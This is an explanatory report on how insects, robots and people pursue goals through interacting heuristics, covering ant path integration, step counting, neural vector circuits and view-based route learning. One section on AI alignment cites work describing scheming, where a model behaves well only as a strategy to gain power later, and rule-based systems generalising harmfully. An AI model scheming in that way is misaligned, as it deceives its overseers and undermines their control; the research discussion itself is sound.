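# Goal pursuit from interacting heuristics in insects, robots and people

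## What goal pursuit is and how it might arise without planning

Goal pursuit is behaviour that continues toward the same end despite disturbances and obstacles. Desert ants show it when they run home from a feeder, and so does a person feeling along a wall for the light switch. A common explanation is that the agent plans by imagining several possible actions, predicting the outcome of each and picking one. Biologists, roboticists and psychologists have all asked whether something simpler could produce the same behaviour, such as a set of rules that each respond to the current situation.

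The classic picture of goal pursuit comes from the American psychologist William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Iron filings on a table fly to a nearby magnet, but if a card covers the magnet's poles, the filings press against the card forever and never go around its edge. James wrote that Romeo wants Juliet as the filings want the magnet, and that he goes to her in just as straight a line if nothing is in the way. But if a wall is built between them, he soon climbs it or finds another way round. James made the same comparison between air bubbles, which lodge under an upturned jar of water, and a live frog, which explores under the jar until it comes down past the rim and up to the air. Romeo can change his path to reach a fixed end, whereas the filings follow a fixed path and reach the magnet only if nothing happens to block it.

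James's criterion of mind was the pursuit of future ends together with "the choice of means for their attainment". Some of the cases he reported are hard to describe as choices. The physiologist Goltz removed the cerebral hemispheres of frogs and put the frogs under a glass bell in water, and they often still swam down and out under the rim. A headless frog with acid on its right knee wipes the acid off with its right foot, and if the experimenter amputates that foot, the frog will often use the left one. Pflüger and Lewes concluded that the frog's leg must move for a purpose, but James declined to say whether they were right. It is hard to believe that a headless frog is weighing its options, so a change of means doesn't by itself prove deliberation.

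### Persistence and plasticity

Later philosophers of biology, including Gerd Sommerhoff and Ernest Nagel, described goal pursuit by two properties of behaviour, without referring to a mind. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, illustrate both with a homing torpedo. Persistence is the tendency to return to a course toward the goal after a disturbance. If the noise of a passing pod of whales draws the torpedo aside, it turns back toward the ship once the whales have gone. Plasticity is the tendency to find such a course from different starting points, so the torpedo reaches the ship whether it starts from the south or the west.

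Nagel's definition of plasticity was slightly wider. According to Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good*, it also counts a system as plastic if it can reach its goal by alternative paths. The filings are a good reason to keep this wider definition. They reach the magnet from any side of the table, and a filing that someone flicks away flies back if it is still in range, so they do rather well if we consider only starting points and disturbances. But they have no alternative path to the magnet once the card blocks the first.

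Lee and McShea give each of the two properties a score. Their persistence score measures how much more likely than chance something is to move toward the goal rather than away from it, from wherever a disturbance has left it. Their plasticity score measures how much longer its actual path is than a straight line to the goal, since even a perfect pursuer needs a longer path when it starts further away. They tried the scores on *E. coli* bacteria moving up a chemical gradient and on a person following a heat gradient, and found that the two scores seem to be partly independent. They treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree and set no threshold for it.

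Critics usually object that definitions of this kind count too many things as goal-directed. A marble in a bowl, for example, rolls back to the bottom after any push and from any point on the side. Nagel tried to exclude such cases by requiring that several independent variables govern the system. Bedau replies with the example of a pendulum hung from a rubber band that stretches and shrinks with the local temperature. Gravity and temperature govern it independently, but it is no more goal-directed than an ordinary pendulum. Requiring two independent restoring forces doesn't help either, because a steel pendulum bob with a magnet underneath has two. Bedau concludes that no purely descriptive condition will work and that an account of goals has to include value. Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, instead accept such cases and count a rock falling down a well as goal-directed,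 though only minimally.

A marble has no working parts but can still score well on persistence and plasticity, so an observer can infer very little about a system's internal mechanism from a good score. The definition describes only trajectories. Some philosophers wanted it to specify a mechanism as well. Rosenblueth and colleagues argued in 1943 that goal-directed behaviour must run on negative feedback, meaning that signals from the goal correct the movement toward it. Scheffler objected that people have searched for the Holy Grail, which sends no signals. *Upper-directed systems* (McShea, 2012) puts thermostats, torpedoes, food-seeking organisms and human goal seeking in a single class, whatever their internal mechanisms. This report needs a definition that broad, because one that required planning would rule out goal pursuit without planning from the start.

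The dung beetle is a good example of strong persistence with modest means. Once it has a ball of dung, it has to leave the pile in a straight line, because other beetles will steal the ball if it circles back. It holds its course over stones, through grass and across an experimenter's hand. In an experiment cited by Babcock and McShea, Dacke and colleagues (2013) fitted beetles with small shields that blocked the view overhead, and those beetles could not find their way from the pile. The beetle gets its direction from polarised light in the sky, and Babcock and McShea infer that it uses no internal map. The experiment shows that the beetle needs to see the sky, but not that it stores nothing. Babcock and McShea also mention neurons whose activity is associated with "celestial snapshots", which looks like a small memory of how the sky should appear.

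### Heuristics, search and maps

A heuristic, as the word is used from here on, is a fixed or learned rule that turns present input and a little stored state directly into a response, without comparing alternatives. "At this bush, walk at this compass angle" is one. (Computer scientists also use the word for a rule of thumb that guides a search. Here it means a rule that acts without one.)

Central search, or planning, is an internal process that generates several possible courses of action, predicts their outcomes and chooses among them. It need not be exhaustive. The forum post *What's General-Purpose Search* (johnswentworth, 2022) describes someone planning a trip to the shops. She first finds a free slot in her calendar, because time is the tight constraint, then picks the shop closest to where she will be anyway and leaves the exact route for later. These shortcuts spare her from imagining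 and scoring hundreds of complete trips, but she is still searching, because she considers possible times and places before she acts.

A cognitive map is a single stored representation of places that can be used to work out new routes between any two of them. The term goes back to the psychologist Edward Tolman, who wrote in 1948 of "a tentative, cognitive-like map of the environment" put together in a central control room. In *No Need for a Cognitive Map*, Cruse and Wehner (2011) complain that this description is loose and offer a sharper test for whether an animal has such a map. They propose that a cognitive system can combine separately stored memories in a common computation, while a reactive system can use each memory only in the context in which the animal learned it. The cognitive system is flexible but slow, since looking for new combinations takes time, and the reactive system is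 fast but rigid.

Rats behave as though they have such a map. Cheng (2012), in *How to navigate without maps*, describes the standard demonstration: a rat learns where a platform is hidden just under the surface of a pool, then swims to it readily from arbitrary starting points. Cheng knows of nobody who has proposed that ants have such a map, and researchers disagree about whether honeybees have one.

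A system can have a goal without having a map or comparing plans, though Tolman's control room makes it easy to assume that each implies the next. A thermostat stores a goal, the set temperature, and pursues a different one if someone turns the dial. (The marble has no such setting, so the only way to change where it ends up is to change the bowl.) But the thermostat has no layout of the house and doesn't predict what would happen if it left the heating off for an hour.

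Having a map is also separate from planning. An animal whose map includes both its nest and a feeder can find the straight line between them without comparing routes, because there is only one such line. A commuter who knows two ways to work only as lists of turns can still compare them, without a map, by guessing at the traffic on each. *Visuospatial navigation without distance, prediction, integration, or maps* (2024) also distinguishes the map from the planning done with it. It adds that a response-based system in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, learns trusted routes alongside the map-based system of the hippocampus and carries them out faster. Individuals differ in how much they rely on each system, so an animal or person that has a map may not be using it on a given trip.

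### Five ways to tell them apart

An animal on its usual route looks the same whether or not it is planning. To tell the difference, experimenters interfere, usually in one of five ways. In the table, "persistence alone" describes a creature with only a stored goal and a set of heuristics.

| Test | What persistence alone predicts | What planning predicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Displace the animal: carry it elsewhere and release it | It continues on its old course or searches, and gets home only if some stored cue happens to fit the new place | If it knows the place, it sets a new course from there to the goal |
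| Block its way | It pushes, turns and tries again until it happens to get past | It picks a way round in advance, and the shorter one if it knows both |
| Remove the reward | It keeps coming back, and the visits dwindle only as the empty trips add up | It switches to the next best option once it has learned that the place is empty |
| Devalue the reward: away from the test, feed the animal its fill of the food or pair the food with illness | It works for the food as before | It slackens at the first test, before it has had any chance to learn that the response no longer pays |
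| Offer a shortcut never travelled | It keeps to a route it has learned | It takes the direct line, provided that it has a map |

These predictions are for ideal types, and they don't all test the same ability. Displacement and shortcuts mainly test whether the animal has a map. Devaluation tests whether the animal's present wants affect its behaviour through a prediction of what the behaviour will bring, which doesn't require a map. Blocking the way is the weakest of the five unless the experimenter records when the animal turns aside, since Goltz's frogs also got round the rim.

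Cheng recounts a displacement test by Wehner and colleagues on the Australian desert ant *Melophorus bagoti*. The experimenters blocked the direct way between nest and feeder, so the ants had to go out by one path and back by another. When an ant carrying food had almost reached the nest, they moved it to its own outbound path, which it had walked many times. The ant searched as if it had never seen the place, rather than heading straight home or back along the path. Perhaps it knew the spot but never uses its outbound memories on the way home. Cruse and Wehner build that rule into their simulated ant, which uses each landmark memory only on the leg and trip it belongs to. But memories restricted in this way are not a cognitive map in the sense just defined, so the test counts against such a map even if this explanation is right.

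Cruse and Wehner's simulation weakens the shortcut test, because its agent can take a new shortcut without a map. The agent uses path integration, a running sum of its own movements that gives its distance and direction from the nest. It also stores the distance and direction of each food source from the nest. To reach food source B, it steers along *b* − *c*, where *b* is B's stored position and *c* is the running sum. Suppose food source A is 30 metres east of the nest and B is 40 metres north of it. The agent walks to A, finds no food and switches its target to B. At that moment *c* is 30 metres east, so *b* − *c* is 40 metres north and 30 metres west. The agent therefore heads straight from A to B, along a 50-metre line it has never walked.

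The subtraction lets an agent do some of what people expected to require a map. It differs from a map when someone carries the agent, because the running sum counts only the agent's own movements. Cruse and Wehner simulated a honeybee moved from its feeder to a spot further north. It flew the course its path integrator gave, then searched, and got home only after it happened to find a landmark from its usual route. A new shortcut is therefore much better evidence for a map when the animal was carried to its starting point.

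### Why AI alignment researchers ask

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Part of the worry is about systems that search for whatever action best serves a goal, and some researchers expect a system built of heuristics to be less dangerous. In *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith contrasts "clean" goal-directedness, in which a goal is separate from a general engine for pursuing it, with a "messy" kind that emerges from a tangle of locally triggered heuristics and desires (shard theory describes people in similar terms). He expects the messy kind to be less robust, and sees some case that scheming, where a model behaves well only as a strategy for getting power later, needs the cleaner kind. But he also calls messiness "quite compatible" with power-seeking, and gives humans as the example. The forum post *Malign generalization without internal search* argues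 that rules alone could be enough for harm. Its example is a lunar lander trained on red landing pads, which fires its thrusters according to where it sees red and so steers competently into a red crater. A commenter replied that a system would still need optimisation to become capable enough, across varied conditions, to pose a serious risk. Insects are a possible counterexample to that reply, and another post, *A phylogeny of agents*, presents the ant colony as a goal-directed system without much central control. Ants that keep finding home across cluttered ground without comparing plans would show that heuristics can be robust, at least at one narrow task. But a second commenter on the lander post gave evidence against that robustness, noting that ants sometimes fall into a "death spiral", following one another in a circle until they die.

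## How an ant keeps hold of where home is

The desert ant *Cataglyphis fortis* lives on the salt pans of Tunisia and forages alone for insects that the heat has killed. A single trip can cover more than a kilometre and last over an hour, according to *Aggressive conflict used as landmark information in homing desert ants*. The ant wanders on the way out, but once it has food it runs almost straight back to its nest entrance, a small hole in the ground. The bare salt pan has very few landmarks, so the ant relies mainly on path integration, the running sum of its own movements. Cheng adds that the ant keeps this sum continuously in the background, even where it could also steer by sight.

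### Adding up the journey

For each stretch of the walk, path integration needs a direction and a distance. Le Moël, Stone and colleagues (2019), in *The Central Complex as a Potential Substrate for Vector Based Navigation*, update the position of a simulated insect at every time step like this:

*x* (new) = *x* (old) + *v* cos θ

*y* (new) = *y* (old) + *v* sin θ

Here *x* and *y* are the insect's distances east and north of the nest, *v* is how far it moves in one step, and θ is its heading, measured anticlockwise from east. A perfect path integrator would do the same sums inside the insect's head. The home vector is (−*x*, −*y*), with length √(*x*² + *y*²).

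Suppose an ant walks 30 metres east and then 40 metres north. Its home vector is 30 metres west and 40 metres south, or 50 metres on a compass bearing of about 217°. Any winding route to the same spot gives the same vector because the detours cancel out, so the ant doesn't need to remember its route. But if someone carries the ant 20 metres further east, the vector doesn't change, because the ant has taken no steps. The ant then runs the same 50 metres on the same bearing and stops 20 metres east of its nest.

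Müller and Wehner (1988) concluded that real ants use a simple approximation to this vector sum. In *Path integration in desert ants, Cataglyphis fortis*, they manipulated the ants' outward routes and found small but systematic errors in the direction the ants took home.

An ant gets its direction of travel mainly from the sky. *Path integration in a three-dimensional world* lists the position of the sun and the pattern of polarised light as the main cues, with colour gradients across the sky and steady winds as extra ones. Light scattered by the air vibrates mostly in one plane, and this plane varies across the sky in a pattern that depends on the sun's position. In 1911, the entomologist Felix Santschi used a mirror to show ants the sun on the wrong side, and reported that they reversed their direction of travel.

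How ants measure distance took much longer to explain. They don't judge it from the energy they have used, because they measure it accurately whatever load they are carrying. Honeybees use optic flow, the movement of the scene across the eye as they fly, but desert ants still get the distance about right in complete darkness or with the lower halves of their eyes covered. The remaining candidate was a step counter. Someone had suggested one as early as 1904, but nobody tested the idea directly until a team of biologists changed the length of ants' legs in an experiment published in 2006.

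### Ants on stilts

The team trained ants to walk 10 metres from their nest to a feeder along a narrow metal channel. They caught each ant at the feeder, altered its legs, gave it some food and put it in a parallel channel to run home. They glued pig bristles to some ants' legs as stilts, and cut other ants' legs to stumps halfway down the tibia. An ant that has run the expected distance without finding its nest makes a U-turn and paces back and forth, so the team took the median of its first six turning points as the ant's estimate of where the nest should be.

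The researchers returned the altered ants to the nest and tested them again when the ants next came to the feeder. In this second test, the ants walked out and back on the same legs. The distances below are medians for groups of 25 ants. The stride lengths come from high-speed video of other ants.

| Legs | Average stride | Distance home, legs altered at the feeder | Distance home, legs altered before the trip |
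| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 13.0 mm | 10.20 m (unaltered) | – |
| Stilts | 14.8 mm | 15.30 m | 10.55 m |
| Stumps | 8.6 mm | 5.75 m | 10.25 m |

The ants on stilts overshot by about five metres, and the ants on stumps stopped more than four metres short. Both errors vanished once the ants had also made the outward trip on their altered legs. This is the expected result if ants count their steps, since the number of steps out then matches the number of steps back. Injury is an unlikely explanation, because the same injured ants got the distance right on the second test.

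Stride length explains the direction of the errors better than their size. The stilts lengthened the stride by only 14%, which alone would take an ant to about 11.6 metres. The team pointed out that ants take longer strides when they run faster, and that the weight of the glue and bristles had slowed the ants on stilts to 0.29 metres per second. When they assumed a speed of 0.48 metres per second instead, the predicted distance rose to 14.25 metres, close to the observed distance. This assumption is rather convenient, but in a follow-up they compared strides at a single stepping rate, 20 per second, and reported that predictions and observations agreed.

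"Step counter" is also a simplification, and the team doubted that ants literally count. *Two distance memories in desert ants* describes two distance gauges in *Cataglyphis*, one based on strides and the other on optic flow. How the two interact was still unclear when that paper appeared in 2018. The stride-based gauge is hard to disrupt by other means. *Accuracy and spread of nest search behaviour in the Saharan silver ant* cites experiments in which *C. fortis* ran the correct distance home both over corrugated ground and after experimenters had removed whole legs just before the run.

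### Carrying ants away

Biologists often move real ants, as in the invented example of the ant carried 20 metres east. In *Uncertainty about nest position influences systematic search strategies in desert ants*, Merkle, Knaden and Wehner (2006) caught *C. fortis* at feeders south of the nest. They released the ants about 100 metres away, behind a sandy bank, on flat ground that the ants had almost certainly never visited. The ants ran in the direction that would have taken them home from the feeder. Most stopped within a few metres of the "fictive nest", the spot that lay at the same distance and direction from the release point as the real nest did from the feeder.

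*Ants' navigation in an unfamiliar environment is influenced by their experience* (Schwarz, Wystrach and Cheng, 2017) suggests that how far a food-carrying ant runs homeward depends on how much of its home vector is left. The researchers set up a feeder 8 metres from a nest of the Australian desert ant *Melophorus bagoti* and caught ants at the feeder, halfway home or just before they entered the nest. The last group were zero-vector ants, which had used up their home vector. When released at a distant site, the ants with 8 metres left ran furthest in the homeward direction, while the zero-vector ants drifted slightly back towards the feeder on average. If the ants had simply learned to run in one compass direction, such as north, whenever they carried food, all three groups would have run that way.

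The Australian ants also show that an ant doesn't always follow its vector to the end. Ants that had just discovered the feeder ran about 80% of the 8 metres before they started searching, while ants with two days' experience of the route ran only about 40%. Schwarz and colleagues think that the experienced ants knew their own surroundings better and so were quicker to treat the release site as unfamiliar. An ant's behaviour therefore depends on both its home vector and what it sees.

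### A vector made of neurons

The circuit that biologists have proposed for storing a vector in an insect's brain is much simpler than a map with an arrow on it. It lies in the central complex, a group of structures along the brain's midline. Stone, Webb and colleagues (2017), in *An Anatomically Constrained Model for Path Integration in the Bee Brain*, recorded from bee neurons and found that two kinds converge there, one sensitive to polarised light (the compass) and the other to optic flow (the speedometer). They used an electron microscope to identify cells that could do the summing, and combined these parts into a complete model circuit.

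In the model Le Moël and colleagues describe, one set of cells represents the insect's current heading, with cells for eight directions spaced 45° apart. A second set, the integrator cells, builds up activity as the insect moves. Each heading cell suppresses the integrator cell for its own direction, so activity accumulates in the cells for the opposite direction. When the ant walks east, activity grows mostly in the cells for west.

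The activity across the integrator cells forms a wave. The direction at which it peaks is the direction of home, and its height gives the distance. Waves are convenient because adding two of the same wavelength does the trigonometry automatically. In the worked example, the eastward walk adds a wave of height 30 with its peak at west, and the northward walk adds one of height 40 with its peak at south. Their sum is

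30 cos(φ − 270°) + 40 cos(φ − 180°) ≈ 50 cos(φ − 217°)

where φ is the compass bearing that each cell stands for. The result is one wave of height 50 with its peak at 217°, which is exactly the home vector. As the ant runs home, new waves cancel the old one, and at the nest the pattern is flat.

Ants can also use the running sum to get back to food. Collett, Collett and Wehner, in *Calibration of vector navigation in desert ants*, argue that this takes a vector subtraction, like the one in Cruse and Wehner's simulation. Le Moël and colleagues show how neurons might do this. They add one memory cell for each food site, and its connections store the wave present when the insect found the food. When the insect recalls that memory at the nest, the cell subtracts the stored wave from a flat pattern, leaving an inverted wave that peaks towards the food. The homing circuit then steers the insect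 to the food with no further changes. Le Moël and colleagues call their additions hypothetical, and no one had found these memory cells when the model came out.

### From a goal to a turn

To use a stored direction, an insect must be able to turn towards it. The best evidence for how insects do this comes from fruit flies. In *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tethered flies over a floating ball and surrounded them with a screen showing a bright vertical bar. The bar moved as the flies turned, as if it were a distant landmark. The flies often pick an apparently arbitrary direction relative to the bar and keep walking that way for hundreds of body lengths.

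The team watched two groups of cells in the central complex. In each group, a small patch of cells is active at any time, and its position corresponds to a direction. The team then suddenly shifted the bar by 90°, so that the fly seemed to be facing the wrong way. In the first group (EPG cells), the patch moved by about 90° along with the apparent heading. In the second group (FC2 cells), the patch stayed where it was on average. The fly turned back to its old course, so the FC2 cells seem to hold the direction the fly is trying to go. The team analysed only trials in which the fly turned back, because they couldn't assume that its goal had stayed the same on the others.

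A correlation like this doesn't show that the cells steer the fly, so the team also used a laser to activate FC2 cells at two places about half the width of the structure apart. If the cells set the goal, activating them at the two places should produce headings about 180° apart. The flies took up headings 166° apart on average. In control flies, whose FC2 cells did not respond to the laser, the headings overlapped much more.

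A third type of cell, PFL3, receives both signals. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* traces the wiring of this region in the fly and shows that the connections of these cells shift directions by about 90°. According to *Olfactory navigation in arthropods*, the shift is useful because it gives the fly two copies of its heading, one shifted to each side, and the fly can compare both with the goal.

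Suppose the fly faces north and its goal is north-east. One copy of the heading points east, only 45° from the goal, and the other points west, 135° from it. The eastern copy matches the goal better, so the fly turns right. Once it faces north-east, the copies point south-east and north-west. Both are now 90° from the goal and the fly walks straight on. If the match varies as the cosine of the angle between copy and goal, and the goal is *d* degrees to the right of the heading, the turning signal is

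cos(*d* − 90°) − cos(*d* + 90°) = 2 sin *d*

A positive value means a right turn and a negative value a left turn. The signal is also zero when the fly faces exactly away from its goal, but any slight deviation produces a turn that takes it further from that heading. The real cells' responses don't follow a cosine exactly, but recordings show that their firing depends on both heading and goal. When Mussells Pires and colleagues disrupted the output of some PFL3 cells, the flies became worse at keeping to arbitrary directions, by about as much as the team's model predicted.

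An ant going home does more than a fly holding a bearing, because it must also keep track of distance. The cells that would store distance in the bee model are still candidates. The fly's goal signal is involved in more than holding a steady bearing, though. In *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila*, flies repeatedly left and re-entered an odour plume, and FC2 activity signalled the direction of the plume's edge before the flies turned back to it.

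### A goal without a comparison of plans

We can fairly call the FC2 signal a goal because it is separate from the signal for the current heading, it stays the same when something knocks the fly off course, and moving it changes where the fly goes. James's iron filings have no such signal. But the steering circuit needs only one goal direction and one heading to produce a turn. It doesn't generate a second course for comparison or represent what would happen if the fly turned the other way. Activating some FC2 cells reduces the activity of the others, which Mussells Pires and colleagues suggest may keep the fly to one goal at a time.

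None of this rules out planning elsewhere in the brain. An animal that had compared a dozen routes would still need to turn its body in the chosen direction, and it could use a circuit like this one to do so. For homing, though, there is nothing to compare. The running sum provides a single vector, and the ant follows it until it runs out or something else takes over. (Some robots that get past walls also depend on knowing where their goal is.)

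An insect that visits several flowers has to choose where to go next. Le Moël and colleagues gave a simulated bee a simple rule that picks only the next stored food vector to follow, not a whole tour. In their illustrated example, the bee discovered five feeders through a mixture of random exploration and memory, and from about its eighth trip it mostly took the most efficient tour. So an efficient tour isn't enough to show that an insect compared tours, at least with five feeders.

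### Searching for the nest

Path integration alone rarely brings an ant exactly to its nest. *Re-Visiting of Plentiful Food Sources and Food Search Strategies in Desert Ants* estimates that ants can't reliably hit a target that is less than a few degrees wide as seen from where they start. An error of 2° over 100 metres puts an ant 3.5 metres to one side, where it could easily miss a small nest hole. Wehner, Gallizzi and colleagues (2002) note that on a salt pan without landmarks, the ant can correct this only by searching.

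A searching ant runs a loop, comes back to about where it started, and sets off on another loop in a different direction. The loops get larger over time. Biologists who followed searching *Cataglyphis* for an hour found that the paths covered about 10,000 square metres, and some ants had walked more than a kilometre. The search was still centred on the point where it had begun.

Coming back to the middle gives an ant another chance to find the hole if it missed it on its first pass. An outward spiral would not allow this, although it would always cover new ground. The same biologists worked out how an ideal searcher should behave. They assumed that the nest is most likely to be near the expected position, with the odds falling off in a bell curve, and that searching a patch of ground lowers the chance that the nest is there but doesn't rule it out. The best strategy is then always to head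 for the patch where the nest is currently most likely to be. A computer model that searched this way produced paths much like those of real ants.

An ant doesn't need a probability map in its head, updated as it goes, to produce these paths. *A simple mathematical model using centred loops and random perturbations* reproduces them with those two ingredients. *Geometrical multiscale tortuosity of desert ant walking trajectories* describes them as a random walk on top of a widening spiral that sometimes reverses. An ant could behave like this without remembering which patches it had already checked. Its rule can be close to the best available strategy without the ant working that strategy out, presumably because ants with worse rules more often died before they found the nest.

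The ant is therefore searching in a different sense from a planner, which takes time to reject bad routes before it moves. The ant checks whether the nest is in a given place by walking there, without predicting what the next loop will turn up. Each failed loop means more walking in dangerous heat, and the ant stops when it comes across the nest.

The path integrator probably helps to bring the ant back to the centre of its search. It keeps running during the search, so when the ant strays from the expected nest position, its home vector grows again and points back there. In Stone and colleagues' circuit, some searching appears automatically once the vector reaches zero, unless the insect can recognise home. But in Schwarz and colleagues' experiment, *Melophorus* ants stopped following the vector early and then searched around the place where they had stopped. If the original vector had still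 been active, it should have pulled the search towards the fictive nest, but it didn't. Schwarz and colleagues suggest that the ant either resets its integrator or adds a second vector that cancels the rest of the first, but their experiment couldn't distinguish between the two.

### When the sum goes wrong

Small errors in direction and distance add up over a journey, so a longer trip should leave the ant less sure of where its nest is. Merkle and colleagues measured this in about 50 displaced ants from each feeder. They recorded the median distance from the fictive nest to the end of the straight run and to the centre of the search, defined as the half-metre square in which the ant walked most. They used both because the straight run doesn't always end where the ant expects its nest.

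| Distance of feeder | Error at end of straight run | Error at centre of search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 m | 1.27 m | 2.00 m |
| 10 m | 2.45 m | 3.04 m |
| 20 m | 2.47 m | 4.30 m |

Quadrupling the distance roughly doubled the error on both measures. This would be expected if the mistakes at each step were independent, because they would partly cancel and the total error would grow with the square root of the distance. A constant compass bias would have quadrupled the error. However, three distances are too few to establish which explanation is right, and the error at the end of the straight run hardly changed between 10 and 20 metres.

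Over the first 40 metres of searching, ants from the nearest feeder also kept to a much smaller area than ants from the two farther ones. The paper describes the wider searches as reflecting lower confidence in the path integrator, but it also points out that an ant surely can't measure its own uncertainty. The rule "search more widely after a longer trip" would be enough to produce this pattern, and the ant's home vector already gives it a measure of the trip.

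Ants make a similar allowance on the way out. In an experiment by Wolf and Wehner that Merkle and colleagues describe, ants returning to a known feeder steered to its downwind side and then followed the smell of the food upwind. The length of this upwind approach depended on how far they had come. If an ant aimed straight at the feeder and passed it on the upwind side, it would miss the smell.

These allowances account for errors that build up as the ant walks, not for the distance someone has carried it. The ant left 20 metres east of its nest first searches an area suited to an ordinary 50-metre trip, but its loops keep growing. The 10,000 square metres that *Cataglyphis* covered in an hour would fill a circle with a radius of about 56 metres, so a displaced ant has a fair chance of finding its nest if it survives the heat long enough.

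## How routes are learned from views and changed after a failure

Since a home vector can go wrong, many ants that forage among bushes and grass also quickly learn what their surroundings look like. In *CATER*, Haalck, Mangan and colleagues (2023) tracked ants until they had returned twice from the same feeding site. On the second return, the researchers caught each ant just before it entered the nest and put it back at the feeding site. All 14 ants searched for a while and then retraced their own paths home, although their home vectors were used up and they don't lay scent trails.

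### Following the familiar view

An ant's eyes are fixed in its head, and its head moves little relative to its body, so an ant walking home sees each part of the route while facing the way it needs to go. In *A Model of Ant Route Navigation Driven by Scene Familiarity*, Baddeley, Graham and colleagues (2012) built a simulated ant that relies on this. The simulated ant first walks home by path integration and stores the views along the way. On later trips it turns on the spot, checks how familiar the scene looks in each direction and steps in the most familiar one.

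In the simplest version of the model, the mismatch for a heading θ is

*D*(θ) = minimum over *i* of Σ (*I*(θ, *p*) − *V*(*i*, *p*))²

Here *I*(θ, *p*) is the brightness of pixel *p* in what the ant sees when it faces θ, and *V*(*i*, *p*) is the brightness of the same pixel in stored view *i*. The sum runs over all pixels, and the minimum selects the best-fitting stored view. The simulated ant takes a 10-centimetre step in the direction with the smallest mismatch, then scans again.

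Baddeley and colleagues tested this in a virtual landscape of grass tussocks, visible only as silhouettes against the sky. Eight of nine attempts on three routes reached the nest. In the failed attempt, a tussock filled most of the ant's view and drew it off course. The memories don't record where the ant was or which view comes next, so an ant placed halfway along the route can carry on from there. It can't follow the route backwards, because the scene looks different in that direction and the ant never stored those views.

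The simulated ant also kept going after it passed the nest, because none of its stored views pointed back. Real ants make learning walks before they start to forage, looping around the nest and looking back at it from different sides. When Baddeley and colleagues added views from such a walk, the simulated ant circled the nest instead of walking past it.

An ant seems unlikely to store hundreds of separate pictures, so the team also trained a small neural network to judge familiarity. The network processed each view once and then discarded it. All nine attempts on the same three routes succeeded, though the team attributed this to luck in the random errors they added to the ant's steps. In much denser clutter, only two of four attempts succeeded after one training run, but all four succeeded after eight slightly different training runs.

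This ant compares several headings before each step, so it isn't following a heuristic in the sense used here. It isn't planning either, because it never predicts where a heading would lead. Baddeley and colleagues admitted that the constant scanning was unrealistic, since real ants on a familiar route mostly walk without scanning.

### When to turn

The scanning is hard to remove from the model because an ant can't tell from the familiarity of a single view whether to turn. Suppose an ant stored a view while standing just south of its nest and facing north, towards the nest. If it now stands just north of the nest and faces north, the scene looks much the same, but the nest is behind it. Le Möel and Wystrach (2020) showed in *Opponent processes in visual memories* that familiarity depends more on how close the ant is to where it stored its views than on whether it is facing the right way.

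They proposed that ants also store views while facing away from the nest, and that these views repel them. The ant subtracts how well its current view matches the repellent views from how well it matches the attractive ones, and uses the difference to steer. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this, and 1 is a perfect match.

| Where the ant is | Attractive match | Repellent match | Difference |
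| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near the nest, facing it | 0.8 | 0.5 | +0.3 |
| Near the nest, facing away | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| Far from the nest, facing it | 0.4 | 0.2 | +0.2 |
| Far from the nest, facing away | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 |

With attractive memories alone, the ant near the nest would score higher facing the wrong way (0.5) than the distant ant would facing the right way (0.4). The difference has the correct sign in all four cases, positive for "keep going" and negative for "turn".

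Le Möel and Wystrach gave this rule to a simulated ant that swings left and right as it walks, with wider swings when the difference is low. They released it in a computer reconstruction of real ant habitat near Canberra. After a learning walk within 2 metres of its nest, it got home from up to 16 metres away. An ant with only attractive memories needed carefully tuned settings to get home from 4 metres, and no settings got it home from 16. Ten views of each kind were enough to beat 25 attractive ones, so the advantage didn't come from having more memories. The ant still homed when its stored views pointed up to 90° away from the correct direction.

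This version converts a single view directly into a turn, so it fits the definition of a heuristic. Australian *Myrmecia* ants alternate between facing the nest and facing away from it during their learning walks, which is some evidence that real ants collect the views it needs. The model also makes the odd prediction that ants should behave alike at the nest and in a completely strange place. Both matches are high at the nest and both are low in the strange place, so the difference between them is near zero in each. Le Möel and Wystrach report confirming this prediction with ants tethered on a treadmill.

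### From a view to a response

The most likely place for these memories is the mushroom bodies, a pair of regions in the insect brain. Signals from the eyes reach more than 100,000 neurons there, called Kenyon cells, through connections that look random. Each view activates a small, distinctive set of these cells. This wiring probably scrambles the layout of the view, but that doesn't matter if the ant only needs to know how familiar the whole view is.

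The Kenyon cells connect to a much smaller number of output neurons, some of which promote approach and others avoidance. Learning works by weakening these connections. When something bad happens, neurons that release dopamine weaken the links from the recently active Kenyon cells to the approach neurons. The next time the ant sees the same view, only the avoidance neurons respond fully, so the ant turns away. A reward weakens the links to the avoidance neurons instead. Neurons further along combine the two outputs, which could provide the subtraction in Le Möel and Wystrach's model.

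Most of the evidence for this circuit comes from fruit flies and honeybees learning smells. The idea that ants use it to learn views is a reasonable inference, because ants and bees have many connections from the visual parts of the brain to the mushroom bodies. Le Möel and Wystrach also cite an earlier simulation in which a simplified version of the circuit could store a 10-metre route.

### A robot on a lawn

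Misiek, Philippides and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Control of Ant Learning Walks in a Mobile Robot*, tried a related model on a four-wheeled robot with a panoramic camera. They marked a "nest" on a lawn at the University of Sussex and put three white cylinders 4 metres from it. Unlike simulated ants, the robot had to deal with moving clouds and a camera that tilted on bumpy ground.

The robot's path integrator trains a visual compass, modelled on the mushroom bodies, to predict where the nest is from the view alone. When their estimates differ, the robot slows down, spirals and spins to look around. Once the accumulated difference reaches a set limit, the robot returns to the nest. After each learning walk, the team carried the robot 12 metres from the nest and gave it at least 90 seconds to home using only the visual compass. They trained six memories from scratch and recorded 44 learning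 walks and 54 homing tests.

On the first walk, the visual compass differed from the path integrator by 86.5° on average, hardly better than the 90° expected from random guessing. From the fifth walk onwards, the difference was 35.7°. The robot's greatest distance from the nest grew from about 4 metres to 15 over the same period, much as real ants go further on successive learning walks. Its homing searches were scattered at first and later centred on the nest.

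The robot could do this despite an error of 36° because the errors changed from moment to moment and partly cancelled out. The raw prediction jumped by an average of 45° within a tenth of a second, and a circuit modelled on the central complex smoothed these jumps to 14°. When the team moved the cylinders 4 metres north-west, the robot's search moved the same way, so it was relying at least partly on what it saw.

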